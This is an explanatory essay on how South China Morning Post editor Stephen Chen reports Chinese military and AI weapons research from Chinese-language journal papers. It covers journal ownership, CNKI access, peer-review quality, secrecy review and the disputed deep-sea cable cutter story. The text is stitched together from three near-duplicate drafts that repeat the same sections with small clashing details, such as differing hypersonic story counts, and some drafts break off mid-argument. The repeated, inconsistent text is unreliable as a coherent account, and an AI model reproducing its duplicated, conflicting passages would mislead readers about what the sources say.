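# How Stephen Chen reports Chinese military AI from journal papers

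## Stephen Chen and the papers behind the stories

Stephen Chen is the science news editor of the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. Much of Chen's work covers Chinese weapons research, including missiles, radars, drones and, less often, artificial intelligence for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. A typical story is based on a paper by Chinese engineers or officers in a Chinese-language technical journal. Few people abroad read those journals, so an SCMP story is often the first English account of the work, and other newsrooms and think tanks repeat it. The value of such a story depends a good deal on who wrote the paper, which journal published it, and why the Chinese authorities allowed its publication.

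According to SCMP's short description, Chen joined the paper in 2006, "investigates major research projects in China" and has produced many "exclusive stories on China research", some of them on subjects "shrouded in secrecy". The description doesn't explain how Chen finds or chooses papers, so readers have to infer the method from the stories. In a story of this kind, "exclusive" usually means that no other newsroom had noticed a paper that any subscriber to the right database could download, and does not necessarily mean that Chen had a source inside the PLA.

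### What Chen writes about

SCMP's machine-readable feed of Chen's stories gives each headline and the first few lines of text. It holds 50 items from 27 July 2025 to 5 April 2026, and 31 of them are about weapons or military operations. That count excludes stories about a launcher for clearing space debris, which SCMP presented as a possible weapon, and a floating platform with a nuclear-proof bunker. A stricter or looser definition could change the total by a few either way. The rest are general science news, on subjects such as thorium reactors, gold deposits, a railway through Laos and the death of the physicist Chen-ning Yang.

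Only four of the 31 mention AI in the lines shown, and all four date from September 2025. On 6 September Chen reported the flight test of a radar that uses AI to keep tracking a target through jamming. Conventional radar had lost the target for about a quarter of the engagement. A week later he reported a study suggesting that AI could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. On 19 September he described a naval plan to defend warships against swarms of up to thousands of cheap drones with lasers, microwave weapons, missiles and AI-powered sensors. The last of the four described an AI-driven "kill web" and compared it with Skynet, the rogue machine network in the Terminator films.

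Four is probably an undercount. In December 2025 Chen described a drone that "autonomously located, tracked and docked with" a tanker drone in flight, but the term AI does not appear in the story's opening lines. Still, military AI is clearly a small part of his coverage of Chinese weapons, which includes more on hypersonic flight and electronic warfare.

References to sources are even rarer. Six of the 50 openings mention a paper or journal, and only three name the journal. This is mostly because of where the feed cuts off the text. In *China conducts ground test of hypersonic ramjet that can change shape*, Chen (2026) names the journal only in the sixth paragraph, well after a feed entry would end. Although the tally is a fair guide to Chen's subjects, it can't reliably show how many of the stories are based on papers.

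The ramjet story, published under Chen's byline from Beijing on 29 June 2026, is not about AI, but it shows that he was still using the form after the feed ends. Items in the feed had already become less frequent, with 42 of the 50 falling in the four months to the end of November 2025 and eight in the next four months.

Other reporters at the South China Morning Post (SCMP) also write stories from journal papers. Its science feed for April 2026 includes a story by Chao Kong about an AI agent that works alongside battalion commanders. In the same week, Ling Xin reported on the military uses of a space solar power station, based on a paper in the journal *Scientia Sinica Informationis*. Either story could be mistaken for Chen's. Readers who attribute every SCMP story about a Chinese weapons paper to Chen will often be wrong, which matters when critics complain about the genre.

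### The journals and their authors

Most of the journals that recur in these stories belong to the organisations that employ the papers' authors. An institute of China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), the state shipbuilder, publishes *Command Control & Simulation*, which printed a 2024 paper on an "AI commander". An electro-optics institute in Luoyang, part of the state aircraft maker AVIC, publishes *Electronics Optics & Control*, where the submarine study appeared. The study's lead author, Meng Hao, is a senior engineer at another AVIC institute, the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute.

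The ramjet paper ran in the *Journal of Propulsion Technology*, which is published by the Beijing Power Machinery Institute, an engine developer within the missile maker CASIC. The institute's own researchers wrote the paper with a team from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an.

Under this arrangement, when an SCMP story calls a paper "peer-reviewed", the reviewers may have been the authors' colleagues. To someone used to Western academic publishing this looks like marking one's own homework, though that may be too harsh. Few people in China can referee a paper on variable-geometry ramjets, and most of them presumably work for CASIC or for a university that collaborates with it, so an outside journal would have to send the manuscript to much the same people.

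Other journals are less closely tied to a single employer. The sponsors of *Systems Engineering and Electronics* include learned societies as well as CASIC's air-defence academy. *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, the source for the space-debris launcher story, is the journal of the Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics and Beihang University, and resembles the flagship journal of a Western engineering society.

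Some of the authors work for the PLA itself. Researchers at the Joint Logistic Support Force University of Engineering and the Rocket Force Research Institute, for instance, ran the simulated "dirty bomb" test that Chen reported in November 2025. PLA universities train officers as well as doing research, so their papers range from weapons design to staff exercises and student projects. Many other authors work for state defence companies, in places like the helicopter and engine institutes above, and would build a system if the PLA ordered one. Others work at civilian universities that do defence research. Northwestern Polytechnical University is the most prominent of these in Chen's recent stories, with both the drone refuelling test and the ramjet. It answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and has specialised in military aerospace for decades.

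An SCMP headline tends to reduce these affiliations to "China" or "the PLA". But a paper from a company institute may describe a product under development, while a paper with the same title from a university may describe a doctoral student's simulation. The affiliation doesn't prove which it is, but readers who don't know it lack one of the few clues available.

Chinese military doctrine helps explain why so many of these authors write about AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping phases: mechanisation, "informatization" and "intelligentization". The last is the official name for bringing AI into warfare. Once a term like that enters doctrine, researchers have a strong reason to attach their work to it, even when AI is not the most important part of a paper.

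### CNKI, core journals and peer review

Checking a story against its paper normally means using China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the subscription database that holds most Chinese-language journal papers. *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post*, a long critique of SCMP's science coverage in *Pekingnology*, an English-language newsletter on Chinese affairs, explains that SCMP does not link to outside sources and that searching CNKI requires both a subscription and Chinese keywords. Most English-speaking readers therefore can't check the paper. Those who do obtain a copy will find it easier, because most of the papers have an official English title and abstract.

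In April 2023, CNKI cut off many foreign subscribers' access to dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks. The restriction did not cover journal articles, which are Chen's main material.

Foreign reporters can evidently still work with Chinese research in bulk. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems. Stanciuc's *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (2026) reports that the New York Times went through over 100 Chinese studies in November 2026 and found military researchers worried that American AI could help locate and strike the country's nuclear missiles.

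Both investigations use the same sort of source as Chen, but they draw on many papers at once. One team's paper can be an outlier, or just bad. When dozens of teams write about the same worry or borrow the same tool, the quality of any single journal matters much less. A large sample supports a claim about what Chinese researchers are working on, which is more modest than a claim about a weapon.

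The reliability of a story based on one paper depends much more on the journal. The usual test in China is whether it is a core journal, meaning one listed in a recognised index of better publications. Peking University's library compiles the best-known list. Papers in core journals count for more in hiring and promotion, and a journal that loses core status also loses good submissions. Many unlisted journals also describe themselves as peer-reviewed, but the term can mean anything from several rounds of review by outside referees to a quick look by an editor.

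*Mechanical Engineer*, a journal from the northern province of Heilongjiang, is near the bottom of that range if Pekingnology is right. It promises authors a decision within five working days and charges them a fee. On an anonymous review site, one author reported paying 3,000 yuan (about $413) in 2024. Another wrote in 2015 that the journal had accepted a paper the day after submission without suggesting any revisions, and complained that the journal had lost its core status.

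The fees are weak evidence, since respectable journals in China and elsewhere charge them, and so are two anonymous comments made nine years apart. The five-day promise is stronger evidence, because it is difficult to find a referee in five working days, and harder still to get a considered report back.

A careful referee can check whether the equations hold and whether the method suits the problem, but cannot repeat a flight test on an unnamed aircraft.

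### Why the papers are public

First-time readers of these stories often ask why China would publish its military research. Thousands of authors submit papers, their employers clear them and journals accept them, each for their own reasons, so publication isn't a single decision by a single actor.

Career rules are the best documented of those reasons. Chinese universities have long required publications for doctoral degrees and promotion, and engineers in state institutes need papers when they apply for senior titles. In 2020 the government told institutions to stop judging researchers by the number of their papers. It also asked that, in principle, at least a third of the representative papers a researcher submits for assessment come from Chinese journals. These changes may have reduced the pressure to publish many papers but increased the pressure to publish some of them in China. Career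 pressure would also explain the fees at *Mechanical Engineer*, since someone who pays 3,000 yuan to publish in a minor journal most likely wants the paper for their CV.

Secrecy review allows the papers to be published without, in the state's view, doing harm. China's state secrets law, as revised in 2024, requires institutions to check information before they release it, and defence journals commonly ask authors for a certificate from their employer confirming the check. Chen's stories may show traces of this review. The AI radar flew on "an unidentified aircraft", and Chen had only "limited data" on the result. The two drones in the refuelling test were also unidentified.

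If reviewers do their job, published papers tend to cover methods, early designs and problems described in general terms, and to leave out anything a foreign military could use against a particular system. A paper may be vague because details of a mature weapon were edited out, or because the authors had nothing more to report, and readers can rarely tell which from the text alone.

The need for exchange between institutes is a reasonable but less certain inference. Chinese defence research is spread over many cities and several rival state companies, and a journal is an easy way for an engineer in Luoyang to learn what a team in Xi'an has tried. The stories often feature collaborations across cities (the debris launcher came from engineers in Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenyang), which at least suggests that researchers look beyond their own institute.

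Some authors seem to be arguing with other Chinese people. In December 2025 Chen reported an "open message" from Yang Shuifeng, a lead designer of China's stealth fighters, who warned against giving the next fighter to a company with no experience of stealth aircraft. His most likely audience is whoever awards contracts in Beijing. Foreign readers who assume every public statement by a Chinese weapons designer is meant for Washington will miss such arguments.

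That leaves deliberate signalling, the idea that Beijing releases research so that foreign governments will notice it and be deterred. States certainly do signal deliberately. At the parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the PLA drove missiles marked CJ-1000 through Tiananmen Square, and state media described their purpose, while the detailed specifications stayed secret. The idea that journal papers are used this way is mostly conjecture, but it should be possible to test it on individual papers, and one story offers an unusually good chance.

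### The deep-sea cable cutter

On 24 February 2025 *Mechanical Engineer* published "Design of an Electric Cutting Device for Deep-sea Cables", by Hu Haolong and colleagues at the China Ship Scientific Research Centre and its affiliated laboratory for crewed deep-sea vehicles. The team had designed a small electric grinder for the robotic arm of a submersible, with a diamond-coated wheel 150 mm across. In a test it cut through armoured cable 60 mm thick. The English abstract gives a "cutting failure rate" of 100%, a clumsy translation that means the cable broke every time.

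About a month later SCMP ran the story under the headline "China unveils a powerful deep-sea cable cutter that could reset the world order". (Pekingnology gives the date as both 22 and 25 March.) SCMP reported that the tool could cut cables at depths of up to 4,000 metres, and that this was the first time any country had officially disclosed such a device. It mentioned that the engineers meant the tool for civilian salvage and seabed mining, then discussed what might happen if someone used it near Guam, where more than a dozen fibre-optic cables serve American military and civilian users.

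According to Pekingnology, the story misled Bloomberg, CNN, the Berlin think tank MERICS and the Lowy Institute in Sydney, among others. A Lowy scholar gave the plainest version of the signalling explanation, taking the "very public unveiling" as a sign that China's purpose was "less technological innovation and more strategic communication".

Pekingnology replied that there had been no public unveiling. The paper had been in a pay-to-publish journal, inside a subscription database, for a month before SCMP found it. I think the reply is hard to rebut on this point.

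## Stephen Chen and the papers behind the stories

Stephen Chen is the science news editor of the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. Much of Chen's work covers Chinese weapons research on missiles, radars, drones and, less often, artificial intelligence for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. A typical story is based on a paper by Chinese engineers or officers in a Chinese-language technical journal. Few people abroad read those journals, so an SCMP story is often the first English account of the work, and other newsrooms and think tanks repeat it. The value of such a story depends a good deal on who wrote the paper, who published it, and why the Chinese authorities allowed its publication.

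In its short description of Chen, SCMP says that Chen joined the newspaper in 2006, "investigates major research projects in China" and has produced many "exclusive stories on China research", some of them on subjects "shrouded in secrecy". It doesn't explain how Chen finds or chooses papers, so readers have to infer this from the stories. In a story of this kind, "exclusive" may mean only that no other newsroom had noticed a paper that any subscriber to the right database could download, not that Chen had a source inside the PLA.

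### What Chen writes about

SCMP keeps a machine-readable feed of Chen's stories, with each headline and the first few lines of text. It holds 50 items from 27 July 2025 to 5 April 2026. Thirty-one are about weapons or military operations. That count leaves out two borderline stories, one about a floating platform with a nuclear-proof bunker and one about a launcher for clearing space debris that SCMP presented as a possible weapon. A stricter or looser reader could change the total by a few. The other stories are general science news, on subjects such as thorium reactors, gold deposits, a railway through Laos and the death of the physicist Chen-ning Yang.

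Only four of the 31 mention AI in the lines shown, all from September 2025. On 6 September Chen reported the flight test of a radar that uses AI to hold a target through jamming. Conventional radar had lost the target for about a quarter of the engagement. On 14 September he reported a study suggesting that AI could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Five days later he covered a naval plan to defend warships against swarms of up to thousands of cheap drones by combining AI-powered sensors with lasers, microwave weapons and missiles. The last of the four described an AI-driven "kill web", a network that links sensors to weapons, and compared it with Skynet, the rogue machine in the Terminator films.

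Four is probably an undercount. The opening lines of Chen's December 2025 story about a drone that "autonomously located, tracked and docked with" a tanker drone in flight never use the term AI. Still, military AI is clearly a minor part of Chen's much larger output on Chinese weapons. Hypersonic missiles and aircraft alone account for five of the 31.

Six of the 50 openings mention a paper or a journal, and only three name the journal. These numbers are probably low largely because the feed cuts off the text. Chen (2026), in *China conducts ground test of hypersonic ramjet that can change shape*, names the journal only in the sixth paragraph, well past the point where a feed entry would stop. The tally is therefore a fair guide to Chen's subjects, but it doesn't reliably show how many of the stories rest on papers.

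The ramjet story, published under Chen's byline from Beijing on 29 June 2026, is not about AI, but it shows that he was still using this form after the period the feed covers. Items in the feed had already become less frequent. Forty-two of the 50 date from the four months to the end of November 2025 and only eight from the next four.

Other reporters at the South China Morning Post (SCMP) also work this way. In April 2026, the newspaper's science feed included a story by Chao Kong about an AI agent that works alongside battalion commanders. The same week, Ling Xin used a paper in the journal *Scientia Sinica Informationis* to report on the military uses of a space solar power station. Both stories could pass for Chen's. This matters when critics complain about the genre, because a reader who attributes every SCMP story about a Chinese weapons paper to Chen will often be wrong.

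### The journals and their authors

Several journals that recur in these stories belong to the state companies that employ the papers' authors. *Command Control & Simulation*, which printed a 2024 paper on an "AI commander", comes from an institute of China State Shipbuilding Corporation. The submarine study appeared in *Electronics Optics & Control*, published by an electro-optics institute in Luoyang that is part of AVIC, the state aircraft maker. The study's lead author, Meng Hao, is a senior engineer at another AVIC institute, the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute.

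The ramjet paper ran in the *Journal of Propulsion Technology*, whose publisher is the Beijing Power Machinery Institute, an engine developer within the missile maker CASIC. The institute's researchers did the work with a team from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an.

This arrangement means that "peer-reviewed" in an SCMP story can describe a check by the authors' colleagues. To someone used to Western academic publishing, that looks like researchers reviewing their own work, though this judgment may be too harsh. Few people in China can referee a paper on variable-geometry ramjets, and most of them presumably work for CASIC or for a university that collaborates with it. An outside journal would have to send the manuscript to much the same people.

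Other journals are less closely tied to a single employer. The sponsors of *Systems Engineering and Electronics* include learned societies as well as CASIC's air-defence academy. *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, the source for the space-debris launcher story, is the journal of the Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics and Beihang University, and resembles the flagship journal of a Western engineering society.

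Some authors work for the PLA. Researchers at the Joint Logistic Support Force University of Engineering and the Rocket Force Research Institute, for example, ran the simulated "dirty bomb" test that Chen reported in November 2025. PLA universities train officers as well as doing research, so a paper from one of them may be a weapons design or a student's project. State defence companies employ many more authors, in institutes like the helicopter and engine developers above, who would build a system if the PLA ordered one. Other authors work at civilian universities that do defence work. One of these, Northwestern Polytechnical University, appears in two of Chen's recent stories, on the drone refuelling test and the ramjet. It answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and has specialised in military aerospace for decades.

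SCMP's headlines tend to reduce authors' affiliations to "China" or "the PLA". But a paper from a company institute may describe a product under development, while a paper with a similar title from a university may describe a doctoral student's simulation. Affiliation is one of the few clues a reader has to which kind of work a paper describes, though it is not conclusive.

Chinese military doctrine helps explain why so many of these authors write about AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the doctrine's three overlapping phases of modernisation: mechanisation, "informatization" and "intelligentization". The last is the official term for bringing AI into warfare. Once a term like that enters doctrine, researchers have an incentive to connect their work to it, whether or not AI is the most important part of the paper.

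### CNKI, core journals and peer review

Checking a story against its paper normally requires China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the subscription database that holds most Chinese-language journal papers. *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post*, a long critique in Pekingnology, a one-person newsletter on Chinese affairs, explains that SCMP does not link to outside sources and that searching CNKI requires a subscription and Chinese keywords. Most English-speaking readers therefore cannot get to the paper. Those who do obtain it have less difficulty, because most of the papers in the critique have an official English title and abstract.

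Access from abroad has also narrowed. In April 2023, CNKI cut off many foreign subscribers from dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks, but not from journal articles, which are Chen's main source.

Foreign reporters can evidently still work with large amounts of Chinese research. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Reuters found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems. In *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that The New York Times reviewed over 100 Chinese studies and found military researchers worried that American AI could help locate and strike China's nuclear missiles.

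Both investigations use the same sort of source as Chen, but they look at many papers together. One team's paper can be an outlier, or simply bad. When dozens of teams share a worry or borrow the same tool, the quality of any single journal matters much less. A large sample supports a claim about what Chinese researchers are working on, which is more modest than a claim about a weapon.

The quality of the journal matters much more when a story rests on one paper. The usual test in China is whether it is a core journal, meaning one listed in a recognised index of better publications. Peking University's library compiles the best-known list. Many unlisted journals also describe themselves as peer-reviewed, which can mean anything from several rounds of review by outside referees to a quick look by an editor.

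*Mechanical Engineer*, a journal from the northern province of Heilongjiang, is near the bottom of that range if Pekingnology is right. It charges authors a fee and promises them a decision within five working days. On an anonymous review site, one author reported paying 3,000 yuan (about $413) in 2024. Another wrote in 2015 that the journal had accepted their paper the day after submission without suggesting revisions, and complained that the journal had lost its core status.

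The fees prove little, since respectable journals in China and elsewhere charge them, and two anonymous comments nine years apart are weak evidence. The five-day promise is stronger evidence, because it is difficult to find a referee in five working days, let alone get a considered report back.

Peer reviewers can check whether the equations hold and the method suits the problem, but even careful reviewers cannot repeat a flight test on an unnamed aircraft.

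### Why the papers are public

The Chinese military research in these stories is published through many separate decisions. Many authors submit papers, their employers clear them and journals accept them, each for their own reasons. First-time readers tend to ask why China would publish its military research, as though one actor had made a single decision.

Career rules are the best documented of those reasons. Chinese universities have long required publications for doctoral degrees and promotion, and papers also help engineers in state institutes who apply for senior titles. In 2020 the government told institutions to stop judging researchers by the number of their papers. It also asked that, in principle, at least a third of the representative papers a researcher submits for assessment come from Chinese journals. So the pressure to publish many papers may have eased while the pressure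 to publish some of them in Chinese journals grew. The fees at *Mechanical Engineer* fit this explanation, since someone who pays 3,000 yuan for space in a minor journal most likely wants the publication for their CV.

China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, requires institutions to check information before they release it, and defence journals commonly ask authors for a certificate from their employer confirming the check. This secrecy review explains how the papers can be published without, in the state's view, doing harm. Chen's stories may show traces of it. The AI radar flew on "an unidentified aircraft", and Chen had only "limited data" on the result. The two drones in the refuelling test were also unnamed.

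If reviewers do their job, published papers should mostly describe methods, early designs and problems stated in general terms, and rarely include anything a foreign military could use against a particular system. This makes a vague paper hard to interpret. Details may have been cut to conceal a mature weapon, or the authors may have had nothing more to report, and readers can rarely tell which from the text alone.

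The need for exchange between institutes is a reasonable inference, though I know of no rule or statement behind it.

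## Stephen Chen and the papers behind the stories

Stephen Chen is the science news editor of the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. Much of Chen's work covers Chinese weapons research on missiles, radars, drones and, less often, artificial intelligence for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. A typical story is based on a paper by Chinese engineers or officers in a Chinese-language technical journal. Few people abroad read those journals, so an SCMP story is often the first English account of the work, and other newsrooms and think tanks repeat it. The value of such a story depends a good deal on who wrote the paper, who published it, and why the Chinese authorities allowed its release.

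According to SCMP's short description, Chen joined the paper in 2006, "investigates major research projects in China" and has produced many "exclusive stories on China research", some of them on subjects "shrouded in secrecy". The description doesn't explain how Chen finds and chooses papers, so readers have to infer the method from the stories. In these stories, "exclusive" may mean only that no other newsroom had noticed a paper that any subscriber to the right database could download, rather than that Chen had a source inside the PLA.

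### What Chen writes about

SCMP's feed of Chen's stories, a machine-readable list of headlines and opening lines, holds 50 items from 27 July 2025 to 5 April 2026. Thirty-one are about weapons or military operations. That count excludes a launcher for clearing space debris, which SCMP presented as a possible weapon, and a floating platform with a nuclear-proof bunker. A stricter or looser definition could change it by a few either way. The rest are general science news, on subjects such as thorium reactors, gold deposits, a railway through Laos and the death of the physicist Chen-ning Yang.

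Only four of the 31 mention AI in the lines shown, and all four date from September 2025. On 6 September Chen reported the flight test of a radar that uses AI to keep tracking a target despite jamming. Conventional radar had lost the target for about a quarter of the engagement. On 14 September he reported a study suggesting that AI could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. On 19 September he covered a naval plan to defend warships against swarms of up to thousands of cheap drones, using AI-powered sensors alongside lasers, microwave weapons and missiles. The last story described an AI-driven "kill web", a network that links sensors to weapons, and compared it with Skynet, the rogue machine in the Terminator films.

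Four is probably an undercount. In December 2025 Chen described a drone that "autonomously located, tracked and docked with" a tanker drone in flight, but the term AI doesn't appear in the story's opening lines. Still, military AI is clearly a small part of what he writes about Chinese weapons. Hypersonic missiles and aircraft alone account for about as many of the 31.

Only six of the 50 openings mention a paper or a journal, and just three name a journal. Much of this is probably because the feed cuts the text short. Chen (2026), in *China conducts ground test of hypersonic ramjet that can change shape*, names the journal only in the sixth paragraph, well after a feed entry would end. The tally is therefore a fair guide to Chen's subjects, but it doesn't reliably show how many of the stories rest on papers.

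Chen was still writing stories in this form after the period covered by the feed. The ramjet story, which is not about AI, appeared under his byline from Beijing on 29 June 2026. The pace had already slowed within the feed, where 42 of the 50 items date from the four months to the end of November 2025 and only eight from the following four months.

Other reporters at the South China Morning Post also cover Chinese military research. The newspaper's science feed for April 2026 includes a story by Chao Kong about an AI agent for battalion commanders. In the same week, Ling Xin reported on the military uses of a space solar power station, drawing on a paper in the journal *Scientia Sinica Informationis*. Both stories could be mistaken for Chen's, so a reader who attributes every story of this kind in the newspaper to Chen will sometimes be wrong. This matters when critics complain about the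 genre.

### The journals and their authors

Several of the journals that recur in these stories belong to state companies that employ the authors. *Command Control & Simulation*, which printed a 2024 paper on an "AI commander", comes from an institute of China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC). An electro-optics institute in Luoyang, part of the state aircraft maker AVIC, publishes *Electronics Optics & Control*, where the submarine study appeared. The study's lead author, Meng Hao, is a senior engineer at another part of AVIC, the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute.

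The ramjet paper ran in the *Journal of Propulsion Technology*, whose publisher is the Beijing Power Machinery Institute, an engine developer within the missile maker CASIC. The institute's own researchers did the work with a team from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an.

Under this arrangement, "peer-reviewed" in an SCMP story can mean that the authors' colleagues checked the paper. To someone used to Western academic publishing this looks like self-review, but that may be too harsh. Few people in China can referee a paper on variable-geometry ramjets, and most of them presumably work for CASIC or for a university that collaborates with it. An outside journal would have to send the manuscript to much the same people.

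Other journals are less closely tied to a single employer. The sponsors of *Systems Engineering and Electronics* include learned societies as well as CASIC's air-defence academy. *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, the source for the space-debris launcher story, is the journal of the Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics and Beihang University, and resembles the flagship journal of a Western engineering society.

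Some authors work for the PLA itself. Researchers at the Joint Logistic Support Force University of Engineering and the Rocket Force Research Institute ran the simulated "dirty bomb" test that Chen reported in November 2025. PLA universities train officers as well as doing research, so a paper from one of them may be a weapons design or a student's project. Many other authors work for state defence companies, in institutes like the helicopter and engine developers above, and would build a system if the PLA ordered one. Others work at civilian universities that do defence research. One of these, Northwestern Polytechnical University, appears in two of Chen's recent stories, on the drone refuelling test and the ramjet. It answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and has specialised in military aerospace for decades.

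SCMP tends to use "China" or "the PLA" in its headlines instead of naming the institution behind a paper. A paper from a company institute may describe a product under development, while one with a similar title from a university may describe a doctoral student's simulation. Affiliation does not prove which kind of work a paper describes, but it is one of the few clues a reader has.

Chinese doctrine helps explain why so many of these authors write about AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the doctrine divides military modernisation into overlapping phases of mechanisation, "informatization" and "intelligentization". The last is the official name for bringing AI into warfare. Once a term like that enters doctrine, researchers have good reason to connect their work to it, whether or not AI is the most important part of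 the paper.

### CNKI, core journals and peer review

Checking a story against its paper normally means searching China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the database that holds most Chinese-language journal papers. *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post*, a long critique in the Chinese-affairs newsletter Pekingnology, points out that SCMP does not link to outside sources and that searching CNKI requires a subscription and Chinese keywords. Most English-speaking readers can get no further. Language is less of an obstacle once a reader has the paper, because most of the papers in the critique have an official English title and abstract.

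Access from abroad has also narrowed. In April 2023 CNKI cut many foreign subscribers off from dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks, but not from journal articles, which are Chen's main sources.

Foreign reporters can evidently still work with Chinese research in bulk. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* that the New York Times went through over 100 Chinese studies and found military researchers worried that American AI could help locate and strike China's nuclear missiles.

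Both investigations use the same sort of source as Chen, but they draw on many papers together. One team's paper can be an outlier or simply bad, but the quality of any single journal matters much less when dozens of teams share a worry or borrow the same tool. A large sample supports a claim about what Chinese researchers are working on, which is more modest than a claim about a weapon.

A story based on one paper depends much more on the journal's quality. The usual Chinese measure is whether it is a core journal, meaning one listed in a recognised index of better publications. Peking University's library compiles the best-known index. Many unlisted journals also call themselves peer-reviewed, which can mean anything from several rounds of review by outside referees to a quick look by an editor.

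*Mechanical Engineer*, a journal from the northern province of Heilongjiang, is near the bottom of that range if Pekingnology is right. The journal promises authors a decision within five working days and charges them a fee. On an anonymous review site, one author reported paying 3,000 yuan (about $413) in 2024. Another wrote in 2015 that the journal had accepted a paper the day after submission without suggesting revisions, and complained that the journal had lost its core status.

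The fees prove little, since respectable journals in China and elsewhere also charge them, and two anonymous comments made nine years apart are weak evidence. The five-day promise is stronger evidence, because it is hard to find a referee in five working days, let alone get a considered report back.

Even careful peer review has limits in this field. Referees can check whether the equations hold and the method suits the problem, but they cannot repeat a flight test on an unnamed aircraft.

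### Why the papers are public

Readers new to these stories tend to ask why China would publish its military research. Publication depends on many separate decisions. Many authors submit papers, their employers clear them and journals accept them, each for their own reasons.

Career rules are the best documented of those reasons. Chinese universities have long required publications for doctoral degrees and promotion, and papers also help engineers in state institutes when they apply for senior titles. In 2020 the government told institutions to stop judging researchers by the number of their papers. The same policy said that, in principle, at least a third of the representative papers a researcher submits for assessment should come from Chinese journals. Researchers may therefore be under less pressure to publish many papers but more pressure to publish some in China. The fees at *Mechanical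 Engineer* are consistent with a career motive, since someone who pays 3,000 yuan for space in a minor journal most likely wants the publication for their CV.

Written rules also require a secrecy review, which is how the papers can come out without, in the state's view, doing harm. China's state secrets law, which the legislature revised in 2024, requires institutions to check information before they release it. Defence journals commonly ask authors for a certificate from their employer confirming the check. Chen's stories may show traces of this process. The AI radar flew on "an unidentified aircraft", and Chen had only "limited data" on the result. The two drones in the refuelling test were also unnamed.

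If reviewers do their job, published papers should favour methods, early designs and problems described in general terms over anything a foreign military could use against a particular system. This makes a vague paper hard to interpret. Details of a mature weapon may have been carefully edited out, or the authors may have had nothing more to report, and readers can rarely tell which from the text alone.

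Researchers may also publish to share work between institutes, though there is less evidence for this motive. Chinese defence research is spread across many cities and several separate state companies, and a journal is an easy way for an engineer in Luoyang to learn what a team in Xi'an has tried. Some of the stories describe collaborations across cities (the debris launcher came from engineers in Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenyang), which at least suggests that researchers look beyond their own institute.

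Some authors seem to be arguing with other people in China. In December 2025 Chen reported an "open message" from Yang Shuifeng, a lead designer of China's stealth fighters, who warned against having a company with no experience of such aircraft build the next generation. His most likely audience is whoever awards the contracts. Foreign readers who assume every public statement by a Chinese weapons designer is aimed at Washington will miss these domestic arguments.

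The remaining explanation is deliberate signalling, in which Beijing releases research to alarm foreign governments. States do signal with weapons. At the parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the PLA drove missiles labelled CJ-1000 through Tiananmen Square, and state media described their purpose while the detailed specifications stayed secret. The claim that Beijing also signals with journal papers is mostly conjecture, but one story provides a good test of it.

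### The deep-sea cable cutter

On 24 February 2025 *Mechanical Engineer* published "Design of an Electric Cutting Device for Deep-sea Cables", by the engineer Hu Haolong and colleagues at the China Ship Scientific Research Centre and an affiliated laboratory. They designed a small electric grinder for the robotic arm of a submersible, with a diamond-coated wheel 150 mm across. In a test it cut through armoured cable 60 mm thick. The English abstract gives a "cutting failure rate" of 100%, a clumsy translation that means the cable broke every time.

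About a month later SCMP ran the story under the headline "China unveils a powerful deep-sea cable cutter that could reset the world order". (Pekingnology dates it to both 22 and 25 March.) According to the story, the tool could cut cables at depths of up to 4,000 metres, and no country had officially disclosed such a device before. SCMP said the engineers meant it for civilian salvage and seabed mining, then discussed what might happen if someone used it near Guam, where more than a dozen fibre-optic cables serve American military and civilian users.

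Pekingnology, which had already disputed an SCMP story about the technology company Baidu in 2024, criticized nine of the newspaper's stories, starting with the one about the cable cutter. It didn't name the reporters because it blamed the newspaper's editorial standards. It said only that a "tiny group" wrote most of the nine, so the list is not limited to Chen's stories.

Pekingnology's main technical objection is sound. Hu's team tested the cutter in a water tank, so 4,000 metres is a design figure, and nobody had shown that the tool works at that depth. Its other objections are weaker. It accuses SCMP of hiding how small the device is, at 5.14 kg with a "fuel tank" of 450 ml. But SCMP called the device "compact" in its first sentence, and the engineers were trying to make it light. The Chinese phrase behind "fuel tank" refers to the oil that fills the housing, since an electric grinder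 has no fuel tank.

A scholar at the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, made the signalling argument after picking up the SCMP story. The scholar took the "very public unveiling" as a sign that China's purpose was "less technological innovation and more strategic communication". Pekingnology replied that there had been no public unveiling. The paper had been in a minor, fee-charging journal, inside a subscription database, for a month before SCMP found it.

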